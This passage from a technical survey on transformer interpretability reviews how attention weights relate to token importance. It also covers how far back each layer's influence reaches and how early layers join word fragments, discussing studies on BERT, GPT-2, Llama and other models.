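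Value vectors in BERT-Base have 64 entries, so the result applies to texts of 66 tokens or more. A smaller example is a head whose values for three tokens are 3, 2 and 1. The weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) both give an output of 2, although the middle token gets the least attention in the first set and the most in the second.

The model computes only one of these patterns, since its queries and keys determine the attention weights. The proof doesn't require that any query could produce the alternatives. So the result means that two very different attention patterns may produce the same output, not that the actual weights are arbitrary.

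Brunner and colleagues propose removing the component of the attention weights that T maps to zero. Only the remaining component, which is perpendicular to it, affects the head's output. They call this component effective attention. In the small example, both patterns have the same effective attention, (0.43, 0.29, 0.14). Its entries don't sum to 1, and in other cases some can be negative.

In BERT, effective attention was identical to ordinary attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens. The correlation between them fell as texts grew longer, up to the maximum of 128 tokens in the data. Effective attention lacked ordinary attention's large peak on the separator in the middle layers and its peak on punctuation in the last layers, although full stops and commas still received more effective attention than the separator did.

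The loss of the separator's peak is consistent with its short value vectors, because changing the weight of a near-zero row of T hardly affects the output. But effective attention depends on the values as well as on how much attention each token received. In a head with one-entry values, as in the small example, it is always proportional to the values, whatever the attention weights are. The values determine more of it as the number of tokens grows relative to the number of entries in each value vector. Effective attention also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out the sink's effect on how much attention the other tokens receive.

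### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were already debating whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested these criteria mainly on recurrent networks that read the text in both directions before a single attention layer.

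In a recurrent network, the average rank correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and the predicted class. Correlations with the effect of leaving out each word were similar. In a simpler network that processed each word separately before attention, the correlations with gradients were much higher, from 0.48 to 0.84. The correlations were probably lower in the recurrent network because it had already mixed the words together, as the lower layers of a transformer do.

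Jain and Wallace also looked for alternative attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to the word "waste", but they found weights that favoured "was" instead and gave essentially the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output for this review by a median of only 0.006.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that this search set the attention weights freely and separately for each text, whereas a real model computes them from parameters shared across all texts. Finding weights that would have worked for one review doesn't show that a trained model could have produced them. The same objection limits what we can conclude from the non-uniqueness proof.

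The gradient comparison has a related weakness, because Jain and Wallace held attention fixed when they computed gradients. This measures the value route but leaves out the score route. Their leave-one-out results don't have this problem, since the model recomputes attention when a word is removed. Those results agree with attention no better than the gradients do, so the low correlations are harder to dismiss than the findings about alternative weights.

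Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of how those vectors relate to words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's classification changed. Removing the vector with the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84–90% of texts, neither removal changed the classification, even though the models typically attended to ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often carry the same signal.

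They then removed vectors in order of importance until the classification changed. Ordering them by the gradient with respect to each attention weight often worked better than ordering them by the weights themselves. In 10 of the 16 models that processed words in context before attention, the gradient ordering needed fewer removals for more than half of the texts. Attention weights can rank vectors wrongly because a vector's effect also depends on how far it is from the layer's output. Removing a vector vⱼ with weight aⱼ and rescaling the other weights changes the output o by aⱼ(o − vⱼ)/(1 − aⱼ), so a vector with a large weight has little effect if it is close to o, the weighted average of all the vectors.

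Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, which fairly summarizes the evidence from that period. None of these experiments measured a transformer's layer outputs, but a transformer head weights and sums vectors in the same way, so its attention weights can mislead for the same reasons.

### Why averages can agree with the Jacobian

Attention does considerably better when many heads are combined. Maiorca and colleagues define a token's marginal attention by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector the head would add from that token, as in the norm-based analysis of Kobayashi and colleagues. They average this over the positions that attend to the token and sum over heads. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 336 heads, they compared the result with the Jacobian norms of the model's output scores, summed over output positions.

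Across 85 documents, the average rank correlation between marginal attention and Jacobian norms was 0.635 after removing the effect of token position. Using attention weights alone lowered it to 0.534. Comparing the marginal attention of one document with the Jacobian norms of another gave a correlation of 0.022.

The reason for the agreement is clearest in a single layer. If attention stays fixed, a head's part of the Jacobian block is the attention weight times a matrix that combines the head's value and output matrices. Multiplying this part by the token's own vector gives a vector whose length is exactly the one marginal attention uses. But marginal attention measures the effect only along the direction of the token's vector, while the Jacobian norm covers all directions. Marginal attention also adds up the heads' lengths, while the Jacobian adds their matrices before the norm is taken,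 so heads can cancel each other.

Maiorca and colleagues found little cancellation. In four trained models, the norm of the summed matrices was at most 17% below what it would be if the heads wrote in perpendicular directions. The token rankings were also almost the same whether they summed before or after taking lengths, with correlations of 0.95–0.98 even when they included the effects of keys and queries. The extension to many layers is less well supported. It assumes that direct paths through one head dominate the longer paths through several, and they support it with an informal argument whose assumptions hold only approximately in causal models.

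Averaging helps because the errors of single heads partly cancel. One head may attend to a token whose value it discards, while another may be saturated at one position but not at the next. Suppose each head's attention to a token equals the token's true influence plus a random error with three times the standard deviation. A single head's attention would correlate with the true influence at 0.32, but the average of 336 heads would reach 0.99 if their errors were independent. The measured correlation is only 0.635, so the errors are probably far from independent. Attention sinks are one possible cause, because many heads attend heavily to the same sinks and averaging can't remove an error they share. Value weighting can remove this error, which may be partly why it improves the correlation.

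Averaging over heads at a single position gives less protection. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) told a model not to use a certain word and measured attention at the position where the model was about to answer. In the conditions with the most failures, average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. Attention to the words "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases.

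Part of the agreement evidently also arises because some tokens matter more than others to any model that predicts the text well, regardless of how it routes information. Maiorca and colleagues computed Jacobian norms for four Mamba models, which have no attention mechanism, and compared them with the average marginal attention of 67 other models, nearly all of them transformers. The correlations were between 0.42 and 0.47, almost as high as the 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Attention can therefore identify the important tokens without revealing how one layer used them.

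## How far back each layer reaches

In the trained transformers measured so far, a token's influence on a layer's output falls steeply with distance, and the fall is more gradual in later layers. Most measurements that compare layers use the whole residual stream, which accumulates information with depth. If the stream after layer 10 depends on a word 200 tokens back, layer 10 may have attended to that word, or an earlier layer may have already collected the information. The results therefore show what has reached a position by a given layer, which can be much more than that layer's attention brought in.

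### Shares of sensitivity in BERT

In 2019, Brunner and colleagues produced an early set of layer-by-layer profiles by applying Hidden Token Attribution to BERT-Base. They used 408 examples (21,723 tokens) from a paraphrase dataset and recorded how much of each position's sensitivity was to the current token.

| Layer | Current token's median share | Positions where another token had a larger share |
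|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

An even split of the sensitivity would give each token 1.7% in a text of 58 tokens, the average length in the data. The current token's final share is about six times that, so it usually remains the largest single influence, even though the other tokens together account for nearly 90%.

Brunner and colleagues also grouped the other tokens by distance. Immediate neighbours had a much larger share in the first layers than in later ones, while tokens eleven or more positions away had their largest share in the deepest layers. Per token, however, the closest neighbours mattered most at every depth. The distant group can still have a large share because it contains many tokens. In a 58-token text, for example, a token in the middle has 20 others within ten positions and 37 further away.

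BERT's attention can reach any position in a single step, so Brunner and colleagues conclude that the model learned its preference for nearby tokens from data. The preference holds only on average, and they report exceptions such as the vector at the [CLS] token, which opens every BERT input.

Hidden Token Attribution's current-token share of only 30.6% after one layer is closer than it looks to the result of Kobayashi and colleagues, who found that an attention block in BERT-base draws about 19% of its output from other positions. The first figure measures sensitivities and the second measures contributions, and they also add things up differently. Hidden Token Attribution sums the gradient norms of all the other tokens, so dozens of small effects make a large total. The context-mixing ratio, which gives the 19% figure, adds the vectors first, which lets them partly cancel. Suppose the other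 57 tokens divide the remaining 69.4% equally, at 1.2% each. If their effects pointed in perpendicular directions, their combined length would be about 1.2% × √57, or 9%, and the ratio would be 9 / (9 + 31), or 23%.

A layer's vector can still identify the current token when that token's share is small. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn the last layer's vectors back into input embeddings. For 93% of tokens, the embedding in the same text closest to the map's output was the right one.

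### Word swaps in GPT-2 and LLaMA

The word-swap experiments that Skrill and Norman-Haignere published in 2023 measured the effect of larger changes, mainly in models that read from left to right. They ran the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, on passages from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts. They then tried to describe each unit's integration window with a simple curve. Of the many functions they tested, a mixture of a power law and an exponential predicted held-out data best in all layers:

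θ[Δ] / θ[0] ≈ c(Δ + 1)⁻ᵃ + (1 − c) exp(−bΔ).

As before, Δ is the distance from the swapped word. The exponential part loses the same fraction of its value with every additional word. The power-law part loses the same fraction every time Δ + 1 doubles, so it falls much more slowly at long distances. The parameter c sets the balance between the two parts, and smaller values of a and b mean a slower decline. All three changed with depth in the direction of longer windows:

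| Parameter | Median in an earlier layer | Median in a later layer |
|---|---|---|
| c, weight of the power law | 0.108 (layer 1) | 0.274 (layer 11) |
| a, decline of the power law | 1.022 (layer 3) | 0.512 (layer 12) |
| b, decline of the exponential | 4.386 (layer 2) | 0.697 (layer 6) |

The two curves below illustrate these changes using rounded medians. The early curve uses c = 0.1, a = 1 and b = 4.4, and the late curve uses c = 0.25, a = 0.5 and b = 0.7. The medians come from different layers, so neither curve describes an actual unit.

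| Distance of the swapped word | Early curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 words | 100% | 100% |
| 1 word | 6% | 55% |
| 10 words | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| 100 words | 0.1% | 2.5% |

Even in late layers, swapping a word 100 positions back has only a fortieth of the effect of swapping the current word. But there are many distant words, and their effects add up. Over a 600-word passage, distances beyond 100 make up about 11% of the early curve's total and 54% of the late curve's. Skrill and Norman-Haignere make a similar point about the small values of c. In GPT-2's last layer, the power-law part contributes 20 times as much to the window's total as the exponential part, because of its long tail.

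They describe the change with depth as a partial transition from exponential to power-law windows. In the earliest layers, however, the exponential part is practically a spike at the swapped word, because with b = 4.4 it falls to about 1% of its starting value after one word. The residual connection would produce such a spike by itself, since it copies the current token's embedding forward. By layer 6, the exponential part halves with each word, so it declines over several words of context.

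The same mixture fitted LLaMA, a much larger model trained on more text. Its windows also lengthened with depth, but mainly because the power law's weight in the mixture increased, while the two rates of decline changed little. RoBERTa, which uses context from both directions, had symmetrical windows that followed a trend similar to GPT-2's.

Skrill and Norman-Haignere also ran the test on a GPT-2 with random weights. Apart from the spike at distance 0, its windows were flat in every layer, so a word hundreds of positions back mattered as much as the previous word. The model therefore learns the decline with distance. It could plausibly learn a power law from text, since earlier work they cite found that the statistical dependence between English words also falls as a power law with distance.

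### Sentence and clause boundaries

Skrill and Norman-Haignere tested whether GPT-2's windows depend only on distance or also on where sentences begin and end. They joined five unrelated 12-word sentences without punctuation or capital letters. They then compared the effect of changing the first word of a sentence with the effect of changing the last word of the sentence before it, both measured at the same distance. If only distance mattered, the two effects would be equal.

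The median difference rose from 0.003 in layer 1 to 0.074 in layer 12, so late layers responded less to a word from the previous sentence than to an equally distant word from the same sentence. LLaMA and RoBERTa showed a similar increase, while an untrained GPT-2 stayed near zero in all layers. In the trained GPT-2, the effect was about the same size for sentences of 8 or 36 words, and it also appeared with sequences of six-word noun phrases.

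Joining unrelated sentences may exaggerate the effect, because the previous sentence has no bearing on the current one. Skrill and Norman-Haignere repeated the test on 84-word extracts from real paragraphs, and the effect was somewhat smaller but still grew with depth. They also looked for a stronger effect at paragraph boundaries in short ChatGPT-written texts and found none. Many of those paragraphs didn't clearly change the topic, so this is weak evidence that paragraph boundaries have no additional effect.

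In *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, Liu and Ding (2025) studied boundaries through the model's predictions instead of its layers. They gave GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B 100 words of English or Chinese and recorded the predicted distribution over the next word. Then they kept only the last 1 to 20 words intact and deleted, shuffled or replaced everything before them. They compared the new prediction with the original using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the two are identical and grows as they differ more.

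The divergence declined roughly as a power law as the intact window grew. It also dropped sharply when the window crossed the start of the current sentence and then levelled off, so damage to earlier text mattered much less once the whole sentence was intact. A GPT-2 with random weights showed no such drop. In a smaller test, 100 people continued Chinese texts whose earlier words were either intact or random, and their answers showed a weaker version of the effect.

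Punctuation was the main cue for the boundary effect. When Liu and Ding deleted the last punctuation mark before the current sentence, the effect nearly disappeared. Replacing the nouns and verbs with random ones, which made the sentences meaningless, only weakened it. At clause boundaries marked by a comma and a conjunction, such as ", but", both models showed the effect in Chinese. In English it was weak in Qwen2.5 and absent in GPT-2. Removing the comma weakened the effect across models and languages, and only Qwen2.5 in Chinese still showed it with the conjunction alone.

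This is hard to reconcile with the word-swap results, since Skrill and Norman-Haignere removed all punctuation and still found a boundary effect. The difference may be that they removed it everywhere. A model reading unpunctuated text has to infer where sentences end, whereas a single missing full stop in normally punctuated text suggests that the sentence continues. Alternatively, the layers may register a boundary without this having much effect on the next word. A word-swap experiment on normal text with only one full stop removed would help distinguish these explanations.

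### Do early layers mainly process nearby tokens?

The Google DeepMind researchers proposed a stronger version of the idea that deeper layers reach further back. They suggested that roughly the first 10–20% of a model's layers specialise in nearby text, partly because the model has to join word fragments before longer-range processing is useful. Later layers would then draw on text from more than about ten tokens back.

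They tested this with context truncation on passages from the Pile, a large collection of varied texts. With five tokens left, the similarity to the full-text stream was high in the earliest layers, fell gradually over roughly the first ten layers, and then levelled off, with a small rise in the last layer. Even with ten tokens, the similarity was usually well below 1. They therefore describe the specialisation as soft. They also point out that GPT-2 Small is known to have a first-layer head that attends to earlier copies of the current token, however far back.

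Similarity varies widely between kinds of tokens, which the median doesn't show. After the first layer, with ten tokens of context left, similarities were extremely high for ordinary words and word fragments. They were noticeably lower for common words such as "the" and "of", and lower still for punctuation. The researchers suggest that the model needs little neighbouring context to process a comma or a common word, so it can begin longer-range processing there sooner. Commas may also collect information about a whole clause, which is often longer than ten tokens.

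One critic objected that the curves for five and ten tokens fall almost together. If early layers used the nearest tokens and somewhat later layers used more distant ones, the five-token curve should fall first. Since the ten-token curve also falls mostly in the early layers, information from more than ten tokens back must be arriving there too. On this reading, the model gradually takes in more context from every distance, and nearby tokens matter more.

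One of the researchers replied that five and ten tokens back are both short range, often within the same sentence. The claim was that early layers seldom depend on tokens 100 back, and parallel curves for five and ten tokens are compatible with that. The critic agreed that we can conclude little from the similarity of the two curves if the boundary is much further back, but asked why the experiment had not included longer truncations.

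Truncating the context to 100 tokens, the missing test, would be a good way to settle the matter. If early layers rarely use text from 100 or more tokens back, this truncation should barely change the residual stream until later layers. If the model takes in context gradually at every range, the 100-token curve should fall in the same layers as the curves for other truncation lengths, but by a smaller amount.

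The word-swap results give some indirect evidence for a separate local stage. Between the early and late curves above, relative influence grows about eightfold at ten words and 25-fold at 100 words, so distant words gain more with depth, as the researchers expected. But the windows also widen at short range, and the fitted curves don't show a depth at which local processing ends. Early layers depend mostly on nearby tokens, but the evidence that they form a separate stage is weak.

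The researchers guess that the rise in the last layer occurs because the stream in the middle layers holds long-range information for later positions to use, and the model removes this information before making a prediction that often depends mainly on the last few words. The word-swap fits for GPT-2 show no obvious counterpart to this rise, since the power-law part declines most slowly in the last layer.

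### Distance profiles from 2026

Recent studies have measured how influence declines with distance in a wider range of models, although they measure the model's final output and not each layer. *How Token Influence Decays with Distance* (2026) computed the sensitivity of the next-token prediction to earlier embeddings in several Pythia models, a family of open research models, and in Qwen2.5-0.5B. After dividing by the value at distance 0, the median sensitivity at a distance of r tokens closely followed

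G(r) ≈ γ + β(r + 1)⁻ᵖ,

with p between about 0.7 and 0.9. An exponential fitted much worse. The constant γ is a floor that the sensitivity approaches at long distances.

The power law appeared on both books and Wikipedia articles. It persisted when the tokens were in random order, although the models could then no longer predict the text well. So the average decline does not come from related words being close together in the text being measured. Models with random weights did not show the power law, which agrees with the flat windows in the untrained GPT-2. Training therefore seems to give a model a general tendency to weight recent tokens more heavily. The boundary effects show that late layers also adjust to the current sentence.

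Maiorca and colleagues found a somewhat slower decline across 16 transformers. They used log-probability gradients and divided each profile by its sum, which cancels any overall shrinkage from a confident softmax. The exponent was between about one half and two thirds, and larger models declined more slowly. In texts of at most 2,048 tokens, between a fifth and a third of the total dependence was on tokens more than 512 positions back. Models without attention showed the same pattern, which again suggests that the decline comes from learning to predict text.

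| Study | Models | Measurement | Power-law exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skrill and Norman-Haignere | GPT-2, last layer | Word swaps, fitted with an added exponential | 0.51 |
| *How Token Influence Decays with Distance* | Pythia, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gradients of the prediction, fitted with an added constant | 0.7–0.9 |
| Maiorca and colleagues | 16 transformers | Gradients of the prediction | about 0.5–0.67 |

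The exponents differ partly because the formulas do. For example, with p = 0.85, a constant of 0.01 and β = 0.99, G falls from 1 at distance 0 to 0.0128 at distance 999. A pure power law that falls by the same amount has an exponent of 0.63. The added constant accounts for part of G at long distances, so the power-law term can decline faster. Differences between words and tokens, and between swaps and gradients, may also affect the exponents. Comparing exponents therefore can't show which model has the longest reach unless the same procedure produced them.

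Maiorca and colleagues also measured the current token's share of the sensitivity, this time from full Jacobian blocks. The median ranged from 22% to 48% across left-to-right models. BERT's last layer had a median of 10.7%, but that figure describes the residual stream while the others describe the scores for the next token, so the difference isn't evidence that left-to-right models use less context.

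Averages and medians can also conceal rare cases of strong long-range dependence. *End-to-End Guarantees for Masked Diffusion Models under Conditional Mixing* (2026) studies a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, and measures how much the visible tokens beyond a given distance change the prediction for a masked one. The average influence declined quickly with distance, but the largest influence did not. A name or number from the start of a document can be decisive for one prediction and irrelevant to thousands of others, so a typical profile may show almost none of its influence. To find out whether a layer ever uses distant text, researchers should report high percentiles alongside the median.

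The layer-by-layer results come from models in which every layer could attend to the whole text. They may not apply to models such as Olmo 3 and Muse Glimmer, where three of every four layers can attend only to a limited window. In those models, reach probably jumps at each layer that has full attention.

### Why conductance shows more recency in later layers

Layer conductance seems to show the reverse. Rahimi and colleagues applied it to GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B and found that later layers concentrate more on recent words. They moved a ten-word window one word at a time through two transcribed stories, three Wikipedia articles and three scientific texts. They excluded the words at the edges of each text so that every remaining word appeared once at each of the ten positions, which meant differences between positions could not come from the words themselves.

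In early layers, about 30–40% of each layer's total conductance went to the last two of the ten words, compared with 20% under an even split. That share rose steadily with depth to nearly 100% in the last layer, where all of it went to the final word. Most layers gave less than 15% to the first two words, but early layers of Llama-3 and GPT-Neo gave over 25%, which may reflect the use of the first tokens as attention sinks. The pattern also held with 50-word windows on the two stories, in a test that used a smaller Llama model in place of Llama-3-8B.

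Rahimi and colleagues explain the rise in recency by the way information accumulates. As attention copies earlier content into later positions, deeper layers can rely on the most recent positions and still use the earlier words. Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, describe the routes involved. A token can influence a later position directly, when that position attends to it, or indirectly, through the positions in between. They prove an upper limit on the total sensitivity over r layers:

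‖∂h_d / ∂h_s‖ ≤ Cʳ [(I + Aᵣ) · … · (I + A₁)]_ds,

where h_s is the vector at the earlier position before the first of these layers, h_d is the vector at the later position after the last, C is a constant, and A₁ to Aᵣ are the layers' attention matrices. For two layers, the product expands to I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁. The terms A₁ and A₂ are direct steps in one layer or the other. In A₂A₁, an intermediate position attends to the earlier one in the first layer, and the later position attends to the intermediate one in the second.

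Indirect routes quickly outnumber direct ones. In a 12-layer model with ten positions between two tokens, there are 12 direct routes, one for each layer, and 660 routes with exactly one stop, because the two steps can use any of 66 pairs of layers and the stop can be at any of ten positions. As in attention rollout, the weights along a route multiply, so each route is weak, and the formula gives only an upper bound. Still, it shows how a late layer can depend on a distant word while attending only to nearby positions. Lee and Clark add that the later position cannot separate the earlier token's content from everything else the intermediate position has gathered.

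To see how this affects the measurements, suppose the model in the two-token example predicts directly from y, the output at the current position. If we attribute the prediction to the vectors entering the layer, integrated gradients give the earlier position 2.29 of 3.76, or 61%. If we attribute it to the vectors leaving the layer, the current position gets 100%, because the prediction uses no other vector. The layer still depends on the earlier token, which accounts for 45% of y's sensitivity, but that token's influence now reaches the prediction through the current position's output.

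The same thing happens at the end of any transformer that predicts the next token from the stream at the last position. The last layer's output at other positions can't affect that prediction, so a score that tracks effects by position must give the last position 100%, whatever the model has learned. Rahimi and colleagues found exactly this, which supports the earlier suspicion that their scores describe positions and not the tokens that started there. A score that tracked tokens would still give earlier words a share in the last layer, because the prediction depends on them.

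Integration windows therefore measure what one position's vector depends on, while conductance measures which positions the prediction uses. As information gathers at the last position, integration windows get longer and conductance moves towards the end of the text, so each result is what we would expect from the other. The architecture fixes the conductance profile in advance, except for how early this happens. A model that collected everything at the last position by its middle layers would show high recency from there on, while one that did so only in its final layers would show a late, sudden rise.

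The profiles were also nearly identical from text to text, with correlations above 0.99 in every layer, even when one of the texts was a story with its words in random order. Rahimi and colleagues take this as evidence that the preference for certain positions is intrinsic to the architecture. But scrambling a text only tests whether the profile depends on the content, and they would have to measure models with random weights to test whether it comes from the architecture. In comparisons of that kind, untrained GPT-2 showed no decline with distance, and neither did the untrained models in *How Token Influence Decays with Distance*. An untrained model would still have the final layer's total focus on the last position, but it might not have the gradual rise before it.

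## How early layers combine tokens into words and names

One proposed reason that early layers focus on nearby tokens is that a model has to assemble words before it can use them. Tokenizers keep common words whole but split rarer ones into fragments, which often mean little by themselves. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "patrolling", whose tokens are "pat" and "rolling". Names raise the same problem even when each word is a single token, since neither "Star" nor "Wars" alone identifies the film. Joining such tokens into one representation is called detokenization.

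### Following one split word

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports finding neurons in early layers that respond to words made of several tokens. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) cites one example from that paper, the word "Libertarian", which the model received as "Libert" and "arian".

The causal mask determines where the model can join these fragments. The vector at "Libert" cannot depend on "arian", so it would be the same if the word were "Libertad". The model can first represent the whole word at "arian". Before the first layer, the vector there contains only the embedding of "arian", which could equally be part of "vegetarian". An attention head can then add information from "Libert" to this vector, and the MLP responds to the combination.

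A single MLP neuron can detect when two fragments occur together. Let s be 1 if the signal from "Libert" has arrived and 0 if it hasn't, and let e be 1 if the current token is "arian" and 0 if it isn't. A neuron that computes max(0, s + e − 1.5) outputs 0.5 for "Libertarian" and 0 if either fragment is missing. Attention only adds the signal to the stream, whereas the neuron's threshold makes its response specific to the pair. The MLP's second matrix can then turn this response into a vector for the whole word.

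### Softmax linear units

Neurons like this are hard to find in ordinary transformers, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues tried to make neurons easier to interpret by replacing the MLP's activation function with a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x).

Here x is the MLP's hidden vector at one position, with one entry per neuron, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Large entries suppress small ones, so SoLU turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same sum, but the first becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Training therefore favours representing a feature with one strongly active neuron over spreading it across many.

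This change alone made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a layer normalisation after the SoLU restored performance but may have removed some of the benefit. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the model can still spread some features thinly over many neurons, because normalisation scales small vectors back up.

Members of the team then looked at the texts that activated individual neurons most strongly, without knowing which type of model each neuron came from. In models of up to 40 layers, they found a single rule that explained most of the strongest activations for about 60% of SoLU neurons, compared with 35% of ordinary ones. In a 64-layer model, the figures were 42% and 33%. They have since become more pessimistic about this test, because a neuron's strongest activations don't show what it responds to more weakly.

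The early layers of the SoLU models contained many neurons that responded to particular words and phrases. One fired on "ing" when it completed "Trending", which the tokenizer had split into "Trend" and "ing". Others responded to "die" in only one language, either German, Dutch or Afrikaans. Some neurons in late layers did the reverse and helped to write a word one token at a time. One fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely as the next token, as in "stragglers".

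A softmax linear unit (SoLU) applies its softmax over the neurons at a single position. Unlike attention, whose softmax runs over positions, it does not move information between tokens. A neuron that responds to "ing" only after "Trend" must therefore get its information about "Trend" from attention.

SoLU makes the neurons at one position depend on each other. If pᵢ is the softmax weight of neuron i, the neuron's output is xᵢpᵢ, and its derivative with respect to the input of another neuron j is −xᵢpᵢpⱼ. In the example (4, 1, 4, 1), raising the third entry lowers the first output at a rate of about 0.91. Gradients include this effect, but a decomposition that holds the softmax weights fixed omits it, just as it omits shifts in attention.

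Elhage and colleagues call their observations about layers very preliminary. Examples of strong activation show that early neurons can respond to whole words, but they don't show that the model relies on those neurons to understand the words.

### Why a fragment attends to the one before it

Kamoda and colleagues asked how attention finds the right fragment, and looked for the answer in the weights of the smallest GPT-2. The input to this model's first attention sublayer can be written as xᵢ = (eᵢ + pᵢ)/σᵢ, where eᵢ is the token's embedding, pᵢ is a learned vector for its position, and σᵢ is the number by which layer normalisation divides. Kamoda and colleagues absorbed the rest of the normalisation into the attention matrices. Apart from the usual division by √d, the score with which position i attends to position j is then

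sᵢⱼ = xᵢWxⱼᵀ + bxⱼᵀ,

where W combines the head's query and key matrices, and b comes from its bias terms. Substituting the formula for x and multiplying out gives six terms, of which four have a substantial effect on attention:

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| eᵢWeⱼᵀ / (σᵢσⱼ) | How well the two tokens match |
| pᵢWpⱼᵀ / (σᵢσⱼ) and bpⱼᵀ / σⱼ | The effect of position |
| beⱼᵀ / σⱼ | A preference for certain earlier tokens, whatever the current token is |

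Some heads have matching terms that fit detokenization well. With "iens" as the current token, head 7's two best matches among all 50,257 tokens were "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". The same head matched "Jackson" strongly with "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". GPT-2 splits "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian", and "Liber" was head 4's best match for "tarian".

Kamoda and colleagues tested this on the whole vocabulary by measuring how well each head's matching term picked out the tokens that most often precede the current one in web text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 scored 0.88. Head 1 scored 0.40, because it gives more weight to copies of the current token.

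The position terms favour nearby tokens regardless of what they are. Head 7 also favours rare tokens (rank correlation with frequency −0.68). A high attention weight on the previous token can therefore reflect a match, a short distance or a rare token. Because softmax exponentiates the sum of the terms, their effects multiply. If nearness multiplied a token's weight relative to other tokens by 10 and a good match multiplied it by 3, the attention weights would show only the combined factor of 30.

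Some heads attend to the previous token almost regardless of what it is, and later layers can use the result to copy repeated text. If "Peter Jackson" occurred earlier and the text has just reached "Peter" again, a later head can attend to the position whose previous token was "Peter". That position holds "Jackson", which is a good guess for the next word. Attention to the previous token therefore has uses other than joining the two tokens.

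The weight analysis doesn't depend on a choice of example texts, but it describes only what the first layer attends to. Determining whether later computation turns "Liber" and "tarian" into a word requires other evidence. Kamoda and colleagues also note that a model should join fragments selectively, since many tokens are already complete words. They haven't explained how GPT-2 does this.

### Reading the whole word from the last fragment

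If a model joins the fragments of a word, the vector at the last fragment should come to represent the whole word. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) tested this mainly in Llama 2-7B, which has 32 layers. This paper and the other studies discussed below number layers from 0, so layer 1 is the second layer.

They began by splitting words that normally form one token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". In each layer, they checked whether the vector at the last fragment was closer to the original word's embedding than to any other in the vocabulary. They also introduced typos, which usually make the tokenizer split a word. Words that always consist of several tokens have no embedding of their own, so for these they inserted the last token's vector into a prompt that told the model to repeat a word, and checked whether it wrote the right one.

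| Input | Success in the best layers | Success in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token word, artificially split | over 80% (layer 15) | 93.2% |
| Single-token word with a typo | about 40% (around layer 15) | 66% |
| Word that normally has several tokens | 64% (layers 5–7) | 77.4% |

The embedding test is more convincing, because neither "ca" nor "ts" has an embedding like that of "cats". The model could in principle pass the repetition test even if the vector only stored a list of fragments to write out.

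In another experiment, Kaplan and colleagues compared 10,000 real words with nonwords, which they made by shuffling fragments while keeping beginnings first and endings last. They used a simple classifier to distinguish the two using the vector at the last fragment. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers, improved quickly between layers 2 and 6, and reached 89% in layer 13. At the second-to-last fragment of longer words, it reached only 61%.

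They argue from the lower figure that the model recognises complete words and not just common sequences of fragments. But the last fragment also adds evidence about how common the sequence is, so the result doesn't fully separate the two explanations. A model may not sharply distinguish words from common sequences either. The real words that the classifier mistook for nonwords were often rare, such as "Unitarianism".

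The MLPs appear to supply much of the whole-word representation. For words with typos, the MLP outputs started to resemble the intended word a few layers before the residual stream did. Kaplan and colleagues also split words such as "eating" into a root and a suffix. At the suffix, they then removed the MLP outputs that most resembled the whole word. Removing these outputs, which came from about 5% of the layers, reduced recovery of the word from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs had little or no effect.

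The test itself causes part of that fall, because they chose the outputs for their similarity to the word and then measured similarity to the word. A second, less circular experiment tested whether the model could name a country's capital when the country's name was split in two. The model was right 88% of the time. Accuracy fell to 74% when they removed random MLP outputs and to 41% when they removed those that resembled the country's name. The MLP outputs therefore also affect what the model can do with the word.

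Kaplan and colleagues measured how much the second token of 5,571 two-token words attended to the first, and compared this with how much single-token words attended to the token before them. The second token attended significantly more to the previous token than single-token words did in layers 1 and 2, but less in layer 0 and layers 3 to 17. The previous token is equally close in both groups, so distance can't explain the difference, although the kinds of tokens involved might.

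### The fragments become harder to read

Feucht and colleagues studied what happens to the token fragments of a word once the model has combined them. For each layer of Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B, they trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to identify the token at a position and its neighbours from that position's vector.

After the early layers, the probes could still identify the current token and the previous one at most positions, but their accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of a multi-token word or name. In "Star Wars", for example, accuracy drops at "Wars" but not at "Star". Feucht and colleagues found this effect in short factual prompts and in names and 80,606 multi-token words from Wikipedia. They call it erasure, and suggest that the representation of the whole word or name overwrites the tokens that make it up.

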